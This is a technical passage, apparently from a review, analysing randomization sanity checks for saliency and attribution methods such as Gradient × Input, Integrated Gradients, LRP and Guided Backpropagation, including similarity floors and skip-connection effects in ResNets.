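Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem and the step to attribution scores cover only a single neuron. For whole networks, they rely on consistency with observed maps, mainly from the VGG-16 experiment. A randomized part with several layers differs from a single neuron in two ways, only one of which is a serious problem.

The easier one is depth. A feature normally feeds many neurons, a case the monotonicity property excludes, and its effects then pass through further random layers. For Gradient × Input, a simple case can be calculated, though Binder and colleagues do not do so. Suppose g consists of fully connected ReLU layers without biases, with independent normal weights of mean 0. The gradient of the output with respect to one of φ's features is a sum over all paths from that feature to the output. Every feature has the same number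 of paths, and random signs make each path equally likely to be open. The gradient therefore has the same root mean square for every feature, however many layers g has. Because the score is the gradient multiplied by the activation, a feature that is five times as active typically gets a score five times as large.

The expected advantage of strong activations therefore does not shrink with depth in such a network. The network is a reasonable approximation of the three layers randomized in the SplitLRP result from *Hidden Monotonicity*, although SplitLRP is a different method.

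Convolutional layers are harder to analyze because a single neuron rarely receives activations from different regions. A 3 × 3 filter receives all channels, but only from nine neighbouring positions. Signals from the fish and the far side of the lake therefore reach the same neuron only after several more layers. By then, random filters have mixed each signal with its surroundings, so the neuron's inputs are no longer the activations of φ. The theorem applies again to each new neuron, but with the statistics of a random layer, not the trained ones in the supplement. It doesn't show how much of the original difference in activation between the fish and the lake remains.

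The map also has to continue downwards from φ's features to the pixels, and there a large activation need not mean a large response. Suppose φ contains two units,

a = ReLU(10 + 0.01p) and b = ReLU(q),

and both pixels, p and q, equal 1. Unit a is about ten times as active as b, so with random weights above them b contributes more in only about 6 percent of draws. But a owes nearly all its activation to the constant 10. The gradient for p is 0.01 times the weight on a, and the gradient for q is the weight on b. Pixel p outranks q in only 0.6 percent of draws, so the map is dark under the more active unit. Gradient × Input gives the same ranking here, since both pixels equal 1.

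Without constant terms, this cannot happen to the same degree, because a ReLU unit's activation then equals the sum over pixels of each pixel's value times the unit's derivative with respect to that pixel. A large activation therefore requires a large total of Gradient × Input scores. Trained image classifiers contain constant terms, in their biases or in batch normalization, so how closely activation tracks response needs to be measured in φ itself, by comparing a map of its activations with sᵢ.

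### Methods that do not weight by activation

The plain gradient lacks the monotonicity property. Suppose a neuron receives x₁ = 5 with weight 1 and x₂ = 1 with weight 2. The contributions are 5 and 2, but the gradients are 1 and 2, so the input that contributes less gets the higher score. Large activations can still affect a gradient map indirectly, by determining which ReLUs above them are on, but Theorem 2 does not account for that effect.

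Consistent with this, Adebayo and colleagues found in an early workshop paper that the plain gradient changed the most of all the methods they tested as re-initialization approached the lower layers. This is only weak support, because noise in the gradient could produce the same result. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues studied the opposite case. They found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, which makes the results similar whatever the model's parameters.

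Their finding points to a limit on what Theorem 2 can justify. The theorem does not require the activations to come from training. At the last stage of the cascade, φ passes on the raw pixels, and if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the large group consists of the bright pixels. The theorem then predicts that bright regions dominate a Gradient × Input map even when the network is completely random.

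Binder and colleagues suggest randomizing layers from the bottom up because this would remove the trained activations first. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, reports that randomizing lower layers changed the maps much more than randomizing upper layers, though its comparison shows only one sample.

Guided Backpropagation is the most awkward omission. Sarpong and Commey call its failure, and that of the related deconvolution method, the most-discussed finding of Adebayo and colleagues. Binder and colleagues say that Guided Backpropagation's maps agree with Theorem 2's predictions, but they do not prove that the method is monotonic, and it is not. In the example with weights 1 and 2, every signal is positive, so Guided Backpropagation gives the same scores as the plain gradient and ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The method uses an activation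 only to determine whether a ReLU was on and ignores the size of its output. Trained activations also could not explain why its maps survived full randomization.

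## Checking how much the model itself has changed

A network's weights can change without changing what it computes. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer network, W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying W₁ by a positive number b and dividing W₂ by b alters every weight, but the output stays the same for every input. A faithful map should also stay the same, so a test that requires it to change would penalize correct behaviour.

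Randomizing a network's weights usually changes the function it computes, but the change can be small. Binder and colleagues warn that randomization tests may give a map a better score for changing even when the model's output has hardly changed. Before judging how similar the maps are, one therefore needs to compare the outputs of the original and randomized models to see how much the model has changed.

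### One redrawn convolution in ResNet-34

Binder and colleagues made such a comparison with ResNet-34, an image classifier built from residual blocks. Each block passes its input through two convolutions (the weighted path) and adds the result to the original input, which a skip connection carries past them. The blocks form four groups. Binder and colleagues randomized the weights of one convolution at a time, always the second convolution in the third block of a group, and plotted the 1,000 class logits before and after for three ImageNet photographs.

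The old and new logits were clearly correlated, though the authors show only scatter plots and give no coefficients. They conclude that the model had stayed largely the same, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

They then randomized the weights of "layer4.2.conv2", the last convolution in the network, and computed LRP maps for the true class, using LRP-β in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the classifier. The maps barely changed. Because LRP can pass relevance back along selected paths, they could also separate the part of each map that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the weighted path. The weighted-path part changed a great deal, but it was weaker than the skip-connection part, which stayed practically the same, and it hardly affected the total.

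The split matters more than the similar totals because it shows that LRP did respond to the new weights. A method that ignored the model would also have given similar totals. However, the comparison is visual and covers only three images. It is also unclear how much of the block Binder and colleagues randomized, because the caption names one convolution while the labels in the picture refer to the whole block. The skip connection in this block has no weights of its own, so it stays the same either way.

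### Why part of the map has to stay

Write h for the block's input and r(h; θ) for the output of its weighted path, where θ stands for the redrawn weights. The block adds the two. If the layers above are roughly linear near the input, with weights v for the class in question, the logit is approximately

f̂(x; θ) = v·r(h; θ) + v·h + constant = A(x; θ) + B(x).

Only A depends on θ. B contains h from the trained layers below and v from the trained layers above. New weights change A to some A′, but B stays the same. Every class keeps its own B, so the 1,000 logits stay correlated.

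Now take an attribution method that satisfies linearity, such as Integrated Gradients. Writing E{·} for the map,

E{f̂} = E{A} + E{B}.

E{B} appears in the map both before and after randomization, and the two maps differ by exactly E{A} − E{A′}. Binder and colleagues again conclude that only a less faithful map could do better on the test, such as one that leaves out the constant part.

A short calculation, which goes beyond theirs, gives an idea of the similarity to expect. Suppose E{A}, E{A′} and E{B} are uncorrelated across pixels. Let β be the standard deviation of E{B} divided by that of E{A}, and let k be the standard deviation of E{A′} divided by that of E{A}. The correlation between the signed maps is then

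β² / √((β² + 1)(β² + k²)).

| Size of the new random part (k) | Constant part equal to the old A (β = 1) | Constant part twice as large (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

These correlations are signed. A new random linear layer on top of φ leaves signed maps uncorrelated on average, so a clearly positive signed correlation needs another explanation. One such explanation is an intact skip path below a trained classifier.

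The scale of the new weights also matters here, although it cancelled out in Theorem 2. Larger weights enlarge A′ but not B. Batch normalization doesn't correct this at test time, because it divides by the variance recorded for the trained weights. Two laboratories could therefore get 0.80 and 0.33 for the same method on the same network only because one of them drew larger weights.

How well the linear approximation holds depends on the layer. Only a ReLU, an average over positions and the linear classifier lie above layer4.2.conv2. But a convolution in the first group has most of the network above it, so the new A′ may switch many ReLUs on or off, which changes v and therefore B. Binder and colleagues therefore require the approximation to hold under enough perturbations of the input. The condition is stricter for Integrated Gradients, because the approximation has to hold all the way from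 the baseline to the image.

LRP does not satisfy linearity in general, but a similar result holds at the addition. If unit k of the sum has relevance vₖ(hₖ + rₖ), and the rule divides it in proportion to the two inputs, the skip connection receives vₖhₖ. This amount does not depend on θ as long as the ReLU after the addition stays active, which fits the nearly constant skip part in the experiment.

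### How much single layers matter

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset individual layers of trained networks in two ways and measured the test error without retraining. Re-initialization returns a layer to the values it had before training. Re-randomization draws new values from the distribution those initial values came from, as randomization tests of attribution methods usually do.

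Restoring a layer's initial values can do far less damage than giving it fresh random ones. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, fresh values in any layer reduced accuracy to chance, but only the first layer was very sensitive to having its initial values restored. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same contrast in 100 larger networks with an average accuracy of 96.8 percent. Restoring the fourth layer's initial values lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while fresh values lowered it by 87. The trained layers evidently depend on the particular random numbers their neighbours started from. Findings of robustness to re-initialization may therefore reveal little about the effect of fresh values.

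Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial values also tolerated new random values, unlike the final linear layer. They suggest that the skip connection dominates the weighted path in these blocks. On ImageNet, re-initializing one block raised the error of a ResNet-50 from 34.7 to 38.5 percent on average, and that of a ResNet-152 from 31.7 to 32.4 percent. These averages exclude the first block of each group, whose skip connection has its own weights. In smaller ResNets on ImageNet, many other blocks were sensitive too. In the journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) call the insensitive layers "robust" and the others "critical".

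ResNet-34 itself is less robust than the scatter plots suggest. In a study of whether weight statistics indicate a layer's quality, Mason-Williams and colleagues redrew the weights of each layer in a pretrained ResNet-34 ten times. For many layers, this reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 73.3 percent to about chance.

The two results are compatible. Binder and colleagues chose four convolutions, all in blocks with an unweighted skip connection. A correlation across 1,000 logits can also stay high when the top class changes. If the logits were normally distributed and correlated at 0.8 before and after, the top class would stay the same only about one time in five. Confident predictions would survive more often, because their top logit is far above the rest. A ResNet-34 with one random layer is not necessarily close to the original model, because the effect depends on which layer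 is randomized.

Transformers have skip connections throughout, so each attention or feed-forward module adds its output to a running sum. As one would expect, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that an image transformer (ViT) was more robust to randomization than ResNet-34, and that randomizing a layer of GPT-2 or GPT-2 Large often had a negligible effect. In the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B, the effect depended on the kind of layer.

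| Layer redrawn in Pythia-1B | Average next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| Attention queries, keys and values | 41.6% |
| Attention output | 42.4% |
| First feed-forward layer | 32.2% |
| Second feed-forward layer | 41.0% |

Restoring the initial values instead gave almost the same figures, within about one percentage point.

Averages like these can hide extreme cases. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, in turn had effects ranging from a 0.6 percent improvement in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to a 63,419 percent deterioration. This range is a good reason to measure the output for every layer tested, although ablating a layer is not the same as randomizing its weights.

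### What a cascade removes

All of this evidence concerns changes to a single layer, and most of it does not carry over to a cascade. Binder and colleagues draw their conclusion about the constant part for single-layer tests. In their cascades, they randomized the final classifier first, according to their supplement.

After that step, class c has new weights v′, and the skip connection contributes v′·h to its logit. The features h are unchanged, but v′ is unrelated to v, so B is no longer constant and the "tench" logit has no special connection with fish. If the new weights are independent and normal, the new logits are independent random draws given the features. Their correlation with the 1,000 old logits averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A correlation of 0.3 at this point would suggest a bug, such as a reset that missed the classifier's weights or its biases.

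The old logits are lost, but skip connections still carry φ's features upwards. The term v′·h is a random linear layer acting directly on those features, so the earlier results for such a layer apply. The features also keep their original positions and aren't mixed by random convolutions, which should help preserve the map's layout.

This help is limited because each random block adds a term of its own. If that term has as much variance as the block's input, h's share of the total variance halves with every block. The skip connections between groups of blocks also usually have weights, which the cascade randomizes.

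| | One convolution redrawn | Cascade through the classifier and several blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old class logits | Partly kept, through B | Lost at the first step |
| φ's features | Reach the trained classifier | Reach a random classifier, diluted by random terms |
| Signed maps | Positively correlated if B is large | Uncorrelated on average |
| Absolute maps | Similar if B is large | Similar if φ responds unevenly and h is not too diluted |

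Zhang and colleagues found that layers that were robust to being reset individually were generally not robust to being reset together. A ResNet-152 performed poorly when all its robust blocks were reset at once, but much better when every second block was reset. Cascading randomization leaves no trained blocks between the random ones, so it resembles the first case, and it also randomizes the classifier.

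In language models such as GPT-2, the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the bottom and vectors into token scores at the top. Randomizing the output layer therefore also randomizes the input layer, so the first step already changes φ.

Neither VGG16 nor Inception v3 has skip connections of this kind, so the additive account cannot explain why SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 on VGG16, or why the junco's outline survived in the 2018 experiments.

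### Choosing an output measure

When a test randomizes one layer, the correlation between the old and new logits is a sensible first measure of how much the model has changed. It ignores any overall shift or rescaling of the logits, just as most similarity scores for maps ignore these changes in the maps. But an attribution map usually explains a single logit, and in a 1,000-class model the other 999 dominate the correlation, so it also helps to record how the explained logit changes across a few hundred images.

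Agreement of predictions, the share of inputs for which both models choose the same class, is easier to interpret than the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the full output probabilities, but it is coarser. When Mason-Williams and colleagues returned the fourth layer of their MNIST networks to its initial values, 96.8 percent of predictions stayed the same, but the probabilities changed considerably. The distance was 0.31, compared with 0.71 for fresh weights, which left only about 10 percent of predictions the same. Loss of accuracy can adequately replace agreement in some models but not all. Across layers, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for ResNet-34 and 0.75 for GPT-2.

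Comparing outputs on unaltered images has a more basic weakness, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. The functions x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ both equal 2 at the point (1, 1), but their gradient maps there are (1, 1) and (2, 0). A faithful method should give different maps for the two functions, but comparing their outputs at that point would not show that they differ.

Occluding the same regions for both models reveals the change. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the first function by 1 and the second by 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers them by 1 and 0. For an image, one can cover each cell of a fixed grid in turn, record the change in the explained logit for both models, and correlate the two lists. This comparison remains useful in a cascade after the old logits are lost. The signed changes will then be uncorrelated on average, but the absolute changes show whether the randomized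 model still responds to the same places as the trained one.

Binder and colleagues used occlusion to check maps against the trained model. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image and tracked the softmax score, the probability the model assigned to the class. Comparing two models requires some changes to this procedure. The regions should not be chosen using either map, since the comparison is meant to judge the maps. Logits are also safer than softmax scores, which also depend on the other classes and can be nearly flat in a random network.

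The measured agreement also depends on what replaces each part of the image. Blurring preserves an image's colours, which keeps the altered image more natural, but it barely changes a smooth surface such as a lake. Blurring the lake will therefore have little effect on either model's output, even if the two models use its colour differently, and the agreement between them will look too high. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different modifications give different measurements. Repeating the test with patches of a contrasting colour would show how much of the agreement depends on the blur.

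## How similar the maps would be for reasons unrelated to the top layers

Two attribution maps of the same image can be similar even if their networks have nothing in common, for example because the attribution method multiplies both maps by the same pixel values. A similarity score of 0.5 after randomization may therefore mean that the method is insensitive to the change in the model, or that unrelated maps of this image would score 0.5 anyway. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the similarity floor, which is the score to expect even if the new top layers share nothing with the old ones.

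The minimum similarity to expect for reasons unrelated to the top layers is best documented for Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly worked it out for a convolutional network with three hidden layers in their 2018 reply to the workshop paper.

### Pixels that score zero by construction

Integrated Gradients multiplies by x − x̄, the difference between the image and the baseline, so a pixel with the same value in both scores 0 whatever the network. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black.

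Sundararajan and Taly simulated how these shared zeros affect the rank correlation. They took two unrelated vectors of 784 random positive numbers, one number for each pixel of an MNIST image, and set a growing number of the same positions to zero in both. With half of the positions at zero, the correlation was above 0.8.

The general value, derived here, follows from the ranks. Let p be the share of pixels that are zero in both absolute maps, and let ranks run from 0 to 1. The zeros tie at the bottom with an average rank of p/2. The other pixels spread evenly from p to 1, with an average rank of (1 + p)/2. The two groups are therefore always half the scale apart, in both maps, which gives the ranks a covariance of p(1 − p)/4. Their variance is this amount plus (1 − p)³/12 for the spread among the non-zero pixels. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

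F = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

If the non-zero pixels have a rank correlation r among themselves, the correlation over the whole image is F + (1 − F)r.

| Share of shared zeros (p) | Non-zero pixels unrelated (r = 0) | Non-zero pixels at r = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At p = 0.8, the correlation can range only from 0.984, when the non-zero pixels are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. The workshop paper's correlations of nearly 1.0 are therefore almost no evidence of how Integrated Gradients responds to the weights. Sundararajan and Taly's remedy was to compute the correlation only over pixels that differ from the baseline.

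Photographs rarely contain that much pure black, but padding or the dark surround of a medical scan can have the same effect. Only zeros that the input and the formula force on both maps belong in p. Grad-CAM maps also contain many zeros because the method sets negative values to zero, but the positions of these zeros depend on the network. If they stay in place after randomization, that similarity is part of the result, not the floor.

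### Scores multiplied by the input

The correlation between absolute maps, measured only on the non-zero pixels, dropped sharply as soon as Sundararajan and Taly randomized the output layer. It then levelled off near 0.4, averaged over 50 images. Their explanation is that the gradient had become effectively random, but the formula still multiplied it by the same image. To check this, they multiplied images by random vectors and correlated the absolute values of the products. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437, so multiplication by the input could account for the whole plateau.

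The figure of 0.424 applies only to MNIST digits, where bright pixels in the middle of a stroke tend to outrank the grey ones at its edge. If all the non-zero pixels were equally bright, the multiplication would add nothing. The simulation takes seconds on any other data set, but it has to use the numbers that the formula multiplies by. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour of their training data. Gradient × Input then gives low scores to pixels near that average colour, and black pixels can score highly.

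The plateau also suggests that the intact lower layers in this network added little to what the image and the formula supplied. When only the output layer had been randomized, all the convolutional layers still had their trained weights, but the correlation was already close to 0.42. If those layers had added much structure of their own to the strokes, the correlation should have stayed above 0.42 until the cascade reached them. This is one small network trained on handwritten digits, and deeper networks trained on photographs may behave differently.

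For photographs, *Playing the network backward* reports rank correlations of absolute maps at full randomization, averaged over 565 ImageNet images.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Multiplication by the input is the obvious possible explanation for the difference between the two rows, although Integrated Gradients also averages gradients along a path, which could contribute. Multiplication by the input cannot explain the 0.15 for the plain gradient on ResNet-50. The normalization layers kept their trained values, so the network was not completely random, which may be part of the reason.

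### What absolute values hide

Sundararajan and Taly did not need to remove the black pixels from the signed maps, whose rank correlation fell to 0.0. Taking absolute values puts these pixels' zero scores at the bottom of both rankings, but when the signs are kept, the zeros lie between the negative and positive scores, where they hardly affect the correlation. The signs of the remaining scores changed more or less at random.

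In the signed maps, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as more layers were randomized, a change that absolute-value maps cannot show. The trained network's maps seemed to highlight entire strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed.

Scaling every map to the full range of brightness also hides the total of its scores. For Integrated Gradients, this total equals the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, and it approached 0 as more layers became random. Some of that fall may be because the workshop paper drew the new weights with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes the outputs small.

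Signed comparisons can have a floor as well. The zeros lie in the middle of the ranking only if positive and negative scores are about equally common. Suppose a share a of the non-zero scores is positive in both maps, with the signs otherwise unrelated. The same reasoning as before gives a signed rank correlation of

12p(1 − p)(a − ½)² / (1 − p³).

With half the pixels at zero, this is 0 for a = 0.5, 0.14 for a = 0.7, 0.55 for a = 0.9, and 0.86 when every nonzero score is positive.

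Some methods often produce mostly positive maps. Binder and colleagues show that, in a ReLU network without positive biases, a method that divides up a positive logit without loss gives each layer scores that sum to a positive number, whether the weights are trained or random. Grad-CAM and many attention-based maps have no negative scores, so signed and unsigned comparisons of them give the same result.

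A signed correlation near zero is good evidence that a method responds to the new weights, but the two maps may still highlight the same places. As with the random linear top layer, signed maps can be uncorrelated on average while the intact layers still determine where the large scores are.

### Why noise lowers the score

So far, the risk has been blaming a method for similarity it could not avoid. The opposite error is to credit a method for low similarity when its maps are merely noisy. Binder and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns this error. For one patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is

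(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ and σ² are the patch's mean and variance in each map, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratios stable. The covariance appears only once, in the numerator of the second factor. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, SSIM is therefore lowest when the covariance is zero. The first factor is at most 1, so the minimum is no higher than

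C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Pure noise has zero covariance, so a map of random numbers that ignores both the image and the model reaches this minimum.

The supplement gives the same result for rank correlation, where the minimum is 0. It also covers the mean squared difference between maps after each is divided by its root mean square. For unrelated maps with an average score of zero, this difference is 2, the largest value possible without negative covariance. In the paper's own cascades, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. The paper calls this "conspicuous" because gradients in ReLU networks are known to fluctuate from pixel to pixel much as noise does.

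The theorem describes the extreme case of pure noise, but partial noise also lowers the score. Suppose that 30 percent of the variance in a map comes from a stable pattern that randomization leaves unchanged, and that the remaining 70 percent is unrelated in the two maps. Their correlation is then 0.3. A smoother method with 90 percent stable variance would score 0.9. The new weights changed neither method's stable pattern, yet the noisier method would usually be judged far better because its score is lower.

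Binder and colleagues offer a second reason to distrust such rankings. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient-based methods under randomization but substantially better in an occlusion test that blurred patches of the image. The result held on another 4,000 ImageNet images and on 5,000 from MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes. Noise in the gradient maps would explain both results. But blurring mainly removes edges and texture, so a method that highlights edges may have an advantage in this test even if its maps carry little information about the classifier.

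One criticism of the randomization test is that it cannot separate the effects of randomization from noise in the attribution method. This is true of a single similarity score, but a second measurement can help. One can add a little noise to the image, too little to change the logit, and compare the trained network's maps before and after. If these maps already correlate at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 after randomization is not evidence that the method is sensitive to the weights. Later variants of the test reduce the attribution noise directly.

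It is also debatable whether fluctuations in a plain gradient should count as noise. The gradient is deterministic, and if the output's sensitivity really does vary that erratically from pixel to pixel, the map shows this accurately. But the fluctuations are no more useful than random numbers to someone who wants to know which region mattered.

### The same maps under different scores

The theorem gives the lowest SSIM for a given variance, but that value need not be low. If map values range from −1 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0036. The table shows the resulting bound for unrelated patches whose scores have the same variance in both maps.

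| Standard deviation within the patch | SSIM of unrelated patches, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 |

A patch that is zero in both maps has an SSIM of exactly 1. Two sparse maps, each with a few bright pixels on a nearly flat background, therefore have a high SSIM even if their bright pixels are in different places. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value makes this worse, because one extreme pixel can push all the others towards zero. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square instead, because the maximum depends on a single pixel and varies too much from map to map.

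SSIM can also fall when the ranking of the pixels hasn't changed. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, the SplitLRP maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 after randomization had an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56, although their histograms of gradients (HOG) had a correlation of about 0.99. A change of scale alone could produce this pattern. If every score were multiplied by k, the rank correlation would stay at 1, while SSIM, ignoring the small constants, would be (2k/(1 + k²))², or about 0.5 for k = 2.4. Without knowing how the maps were normalized, one cannot take the lower SSIM as evidence that SplitLRP responded usefully to the randomized layers.

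Cosine similarity has a high floor for maps without negative scores. Let c be the standard deviation of a map's scores divided by their mean. For two unrelated non-negative maps, the expected cosine is about

1/√((1 + c_A²)(1 + c_B²)).

If the scores in both maps vary independently by only 20 percent around their mean, the cosine similarity is 0.96. Even two maps made of the absolute values of independent, zero-mean normal noise have a cosine similarity of 2/π, or about 0.64.

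Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, compared maps from trained and fully randomized versions of a small transformer for medical images. The model divides each image into 196 patches and computes evidence for the class from every patch. A softmax turns this evidence into a map of positive scores that add up to 1. The comparison used 28 images, four from each of seven data sets.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
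|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE hides random parts of the image and scores each patch by the output when it was visible. qZACH-ViT's own map barely changed as measured by cosine, but its patch rank correlation became slightly negative and its overlap fell to the chance level of about 0.10. Angelakis points out that cosine is unreliable for smooth non-negative maps. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a cosine of 0.963 for unrelated maps whose scores vary by about 20 percent.

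The table does not support Angelakis's further claim that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures in the study, the fourth being Jensen–Shannon divergence. Integrated Gradients had the lowest cosine, but its top patches overlapped more than twice as often as chance would predict, and more often than those of qZACH-ViT's own map. With only 28 images, small differences in rank correlation mean little, but the order of the methods clearly depends on which score is used.

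*Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. Its stated concern is that similarity can stay deceptively high because input structure and activation scales survive randomization; it doesn't give Theorem 1 as the reason. This concern applies equally to the two scores it keeps, the rank correlation of absolute values and the HOG correlation, so dropping SSIM doesn't remove the difficulty.

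LIME and KernelSHAP switch groups of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, on and off and estimate how much each group contributes. The superpixels come from the image, so the edges in the map stay in the same places whatever the network computes. In the paper's own results for a fully randomized VGG-16, both methods had a HOG correlation of about 0.86, but their rank correlations were only 0.26 for LIME and 0.08 for KernelSHAP.

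### Comparing two random networks

Each formula above isolates one cause of similarity. To measure the combined effect of the image, the architecture and the formula, one can randomize two copies of the network independently and compare their maps. *Playing the network backward* makes this comparison with its own distance measure, which compares the paths along which two networks pass attribution backward and has a maximum of 1. The distance, averaged over 500 pairs of random networks, was between 0.94 and 0.97 in five of six cases. A distance of 0.95 between a trained and a random network is therefore about as large as the distance between two random ones.

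Comparing the maps of two random networks likewise gives a reference value for map similarity, but not a strict minimum. A trained network may rely on parts of the image that random networks rarely emphasize, so its maps can be less similar to a random network's maps than two random networks' maps are to each other.

Studies still often judge similarity against zero. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases from photographs, ran a cascade on 40 images of apple leaves to compare Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. It treated similarity near zero as the sign that a method depends on the learned weights.

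| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. But SmoothGrad scores 0.26 in the last row, where no trained layers remain, which gives a rough idea of how much similarity image structure produces by itself. The image alone is therefore unlikely to account for 0.75 or 0.81. Most of the drop came later, with similarity falling to 0.32 once the next four feature blocks were also random, so much of the early similarity seems to have depended on trained weights below the classifier. SmoothGrad's averaging also removes noise, which would raise its scores relative to a plain gradient's at every stage where a stable pattern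 remains.

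## Telling lower-layer signal from a method that ignores the top layers

A map may stay well above its similarity floor while the top layers are random because the lower layers are intact, or because the attribution method ignores what the top layers do. Ignoring them would be a serious defect, since the top layers determine whether the network outputs "tench" or "golf ball". A cascade can fail to distinguish such a method from a faithful one, because both can produce maps that change little while only g is random and change more once the cascade reaches φ.

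Researchers have worked out how the information is lost in two families of methods: Guided Backpropagation and its relatives, and LRP rules that pass back mostly positive relevance. The lower-layer argument does not justify this loss, because a faithful map must still show what g does with its input features.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small network with random weights: a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Take one patch y of the image and N random filters w₁, …, w_N. Let Vᵢ be the weight from filter i's output at that patch to the explained logit. All the weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Guided Backpropagation then gives the patch the scores

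Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢ) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition comes from the ordinary derivative of the ReLU, and max(0, Vᵢ) from the method's rule of setting negative signals to zero.

With many filters, the sum is close to N times the average of its terms. The first factor, max(0, Vᵢ), averages c/√(2π). The filters that satisfy wᵢ·y > 0 all lean towards y, and their components in other directions cancel, so the rest of the term averages (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖. The map at this patch is therefore approximately

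N · (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

which is the patch itself at a different scale. The class does not appear in the result. The plain gradient has Vᵢ in place of max(0, Vᵢ), and Vᵢ averages 0, so the same network gives a gradient map of noise.

DeconvNet, an older method, also sets negative signals to zero on the way back but leaves out the condition wᵢ·y > 0. Without that condition, the average of wᵢ is 0, so DeconvNet gives noise in this network too. If the network has max-pooling, DeconvNet recovers the image much as Guided Backpropagation does, because max-pooling mostly selects active units and so restores the missing condition.

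Guided Backpropagation's recovery of the input image depends on small patches. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the patch is the whole image, and Guided Backpropagation gave only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, it gave a poorer picture than it did with a convolutional layer of 64 filters.

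Trained filters respond to only some patches, so in a trained network the method recovers only part of the image. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the map of a tabby cat reproduced every fine detail, while in the trained VGG-16 much of the background disappeared. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a given layer and left everything above it random. The map lost more and more background as the trained part grew from the first convolution to conv5-1, the eleventh of 13 convolutional layers. Loading trained weights into the remaining layers, including all three dense layers, made almost no further difference.

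The lower layers therefore shape a Guided Backpropagation map, as the lower-layer explanation requires, but the top layers contribute almost nothing. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the weights into the first dense layer, whose histograms look alike for two neurons picked at random. If each neuron sends back nearly the same picture, any positively weighted average of these pictures will also look nearly the same. Weights with similar histograms can still be arranged differently, so the inference that the pictures match is only approximate, but the experiment supports it.

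The 2018 finding that Guided Backpropagation maps survive even full randomization needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, obtained different maps for this method and confirmed that the implementation Adebayo and colleagues had used contained a bug, which kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The method is still insensitive to the top layers, since its maps also stayed the same when Sixt, Granz and Landgraf randomized the last layer of their own network.

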